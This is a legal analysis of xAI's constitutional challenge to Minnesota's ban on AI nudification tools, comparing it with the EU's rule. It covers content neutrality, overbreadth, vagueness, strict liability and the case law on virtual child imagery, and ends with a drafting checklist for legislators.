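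xAI has the stronger argument on whether Minnesota's ban is content-neutral. The Attorney General says it is, because it targets a harm and not an idea, and treats politicians and pop stars alike. That shows the ban doesn't favour one viewpoint, but a law can be neutral between viewpoints and still depend on content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a good motive does not make a law content-neutral if its text draws distinctions by content. An official applying Minnesota's ban has to look at a picture and decide whether it shows an intimate part. The state points out that the Court allowed some inspection of content in a 2022 case about billboards, but there an official read a sign only to find out whether it advertised something located elsewhere.

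Strict scrutiny would not necessarily defeat the ban. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent and upheld it. The case therefore helps the state by showing that a law restricting such images can survive strict scrutiny, not by showing that the Constitution leaves them unprotected, as the Attorney General claims. However, the law in *Casillas* applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and who knew, or should have known, that the person shown did not consent. It also listed exceptions, for instance for medical and educational purposes. The nudification ban has none of these limits.

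It is harder to decide whether less restrictive means exist. Minnesota compares laws on dissemination to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. Such laws work only after somebody finds the image, and a prosecution also requires identifying a culprit within the state's reach. More than half of victims don't know who did it, according to testimony to the legislature. The harm also begins before anyone shares the picture. One witness said a friend of over 20 years had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account to make pornographic images of her, and had done the same to more than 80 other women.

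This is a convincing answer to the alternatives xAI proposed, all of which apply after the image exists. It doesn't address a rule like the EU's, which also targets the tool but exempts providers with adequate safeguards. Minnesota could reply that an alternative must work at least as well as the ban, the standard in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), and that every filter lets some images through. The state would then have to explain why the few images that filters miss justify removing the feature from everyone, which is easier to do for CSAM than for images of shirtless politicians.

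### Overbreadth

xAI is mainly attacking the statute as a whole, not one application of it. Lawyers call this a facial challenge. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down an entire law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional when compared with its legitimate ones. The doctrine exists because people may give up lawful speech rather than risk a penalty, so nobody would ever bring the individual cases to court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed that such challenges are hard to win and that the challenger must address the law's full range of applications.

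The Attorney General says xAI has not tried to. The company describes colouring pages and restored family photographs, which the ban does not cover. It has given no figures for protected pictures the ban covers. In its own complaint, the company counts tens of thousands of reports of apparent CSAM.

That criticism is fair, but the comparison depends on what counts as an intimate part. If male chests count, harmless edits of men at the beach could be a large share of what the ban covers. If only women's breasts count, most of that problem disappears. The Attorney General suggests asking the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret the term. But he also defends a broad reading, arguing that putting a fully clothed person into a pair of Speedos violates their dignity even though a competitive swimmer chooses to wear them. It will be hard for the state to argue for a narrow definition and defend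 a broad one in the same case.

The state's first answer to the satire objection is that the ban covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe, and nobody takes parody as fact. This confuses believing that the pictured event happened with believing that the body shown is the person's own. For example, a viewer can know that a senator never wrestled a bear and still believe that the bare chest in the picture is his.

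Its second answer is that people can make the same picture in other ways. A satirist can use Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The judges in *Green* similarly reasoned that a teacher who wanted to copy a film clip from a DVD for her class could use an ordinary player instead. The argument works for most consensual nudes, but not for a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, since she can't photograph a result that doesn't exist yet. It is also less convincing for satirists who can't use editing software, although a legislature may reasonably decide that their loss matters less than the abuse.

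### Fair notice and strict liability

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they like. xAI's listed claims do not include vagueness, but Minnesota's exemption for services that require "technical skill" could be challenged as vague, because it is unclear how it applies to an image editor with both brushes and an AI generator.

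The leading case on dual-use goods is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to study the laws that affect them and can ask officials for clarification, and that uncertainty matters less when the penalties are civil. It added that a vague law is fairer if it requires knowledge, because it then spares people who broke it without realising. Courts are stricter when a vague law affects speech.

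In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers strictly liable for stocking obscene books, punishing them even if they did not know what the books contained. A bookseller under such a law would sell only what he had read, so the public would lose lawful books as well as obscene ones. A provider of an image generator is in a similar position, except that it can inspect each picture automatically and faces a civil penalty, not prison.

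The Attorney General replies that xAI can count the illegal uses of its tool. This is a good reason to hold a provider responsible for what it knows or could easily discover, but not to punish it regardless of what it knew. The ban would punish a provider that had done everything possible just as it would punish one that ignored the problem.

### Images of children who do not exist

American law treats fake sexual images of children differently depending on whether a real child is recognisable. In 1996, Congress tried to ban both kinds by prohibiting any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy wrote that earlier cases had denied protection to child pornography because making it abuses a child, whereas making virtual images creates no victim. The government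 argued that virtual images encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people for real ones. Kennedy answered that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

The decision left two ways to punish such images. Nobody in the case had challenged the ban on altering innocent pictures of real children, and Kennedy noted that those pictures affect real children's interests. The Eighth Circuit later upheld a conviction over such an image in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), applying strict scrutiny. The state can also ban obscenity, meaning material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value. In 2003 Congress passed a statute on obscene images of minors, which applies even if the child depicted does not exist.

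Prosecutors used that statute in *United States v. Anderegg*, against a Wisconsin man accused of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion and sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge but let the production and distribution charges stand. He based the dismissal on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects people who keep obscene material in their homes. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit.

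The ruling affects a ban on the tool less than it affects a ban on the image. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Reidel* (1971) that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to sell it, so a hosted service cannot rely on its customers' privacy. A rule against possessing a model file at home would be easier to challenge, especially if the model also makes lawful pictures.

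*Ashcroft* matters more, because a ban on a tool can suppress lawful pictures in order to prevent unlawful ones. If an American legislature copied the EU's ban on systems that generate CSAM, the law would cover images of invented children even when the images were not obscene, and courts would probably strike it down. Minnesota avoids this problem because its ban applies only to images of identifiable people. *Ashcroft* may weaken with time. Justice Thomas wrote separately that the government might have a stronger case if defendants began to escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-made, and that claim is much more plausible now than it was in 2002.

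### The EU's proportionality test

European judges would approach a ban differently. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, the arts and business, as well as human dignity, private life and the rights of the child. Under Article 52, a law may limit one of these rights if it respects the right's essence, is proportionate, and is necessary to serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. A court therefore weighs the satirist's right against the depicted person's, without first presuming that a law based on content is invalid.

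Recital 14 of the EU regulation applies this test to the nudification ban. It relies on three limits: the ban covers only realistic depictions, the person depicted must be identifiable, and a provider with reasonable safeguards is not in breach. Minnesota's ban has the first two limits but no exception for providers with reasonable safeguards.

A recital gives only the legislature's view, and the Court of Justice could disagree. The limit based on "adequate" safeguards also weakens fair notice, because "adequate" is vague. The Charter requires criminal offences to be clearly defined in advance, so the vagueness would matter most in a member state that adds criminal penalties.

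### A drafter's checklist

The following points would help a capability rule survive a challenge in the United States, and most would also help under the Charter.

1. Define the forbidden output narrowly. List the body parts in the statute itself, and leave out men's chests and ordinary swimwear. For adults, require a realistic image of an identifiable person who did not consent to it. For children, cover identifiable children and obscene images of invented ones. xAI's shirtless politician shows what happens when a legislature borrows a definition from another law, and *Ashcroft* shows the danger of "appears to be".

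2. State the required mental element. A provider could be liable if it knew that users could reliably get the output, or would have found out through reasonable testing. *Smith v. California* supports this, as does the contrast with the law in *Casillas*. Minnesota's legislature has used such wording before, since its election-deepfake law applies to a person who "knows or reasonably should know" that the material is fake.

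3. Provide a safe harbour for measured safeguards. The law could protect a provider whose system stays below a set failure rate in a published test and who corrects reported faults by a deadline. This answers xAI's complaint about providers that enforce their own rules, and it gives the fair notice that *Hoffman Estates* requires. It also makes it harder for a challenger to point to a less restrictive alternative, because the statute already contains the most obvious one.

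4. Protect testing and research. Under Minnesota's wording, a provider that lets a laboratory try its unfiltered editor on a consenting volunteer is allowing nudification. The protection should be part of the definition of the offence, so that the state has to prove that the work was not authorised testing. In *Ashcroft*, the government pointed to a defence for people who could prove that they had used only adult actors. The Court found the defence incomplete, and saw serious constitutional difficulties in making speakers prove that their speech was lawful.
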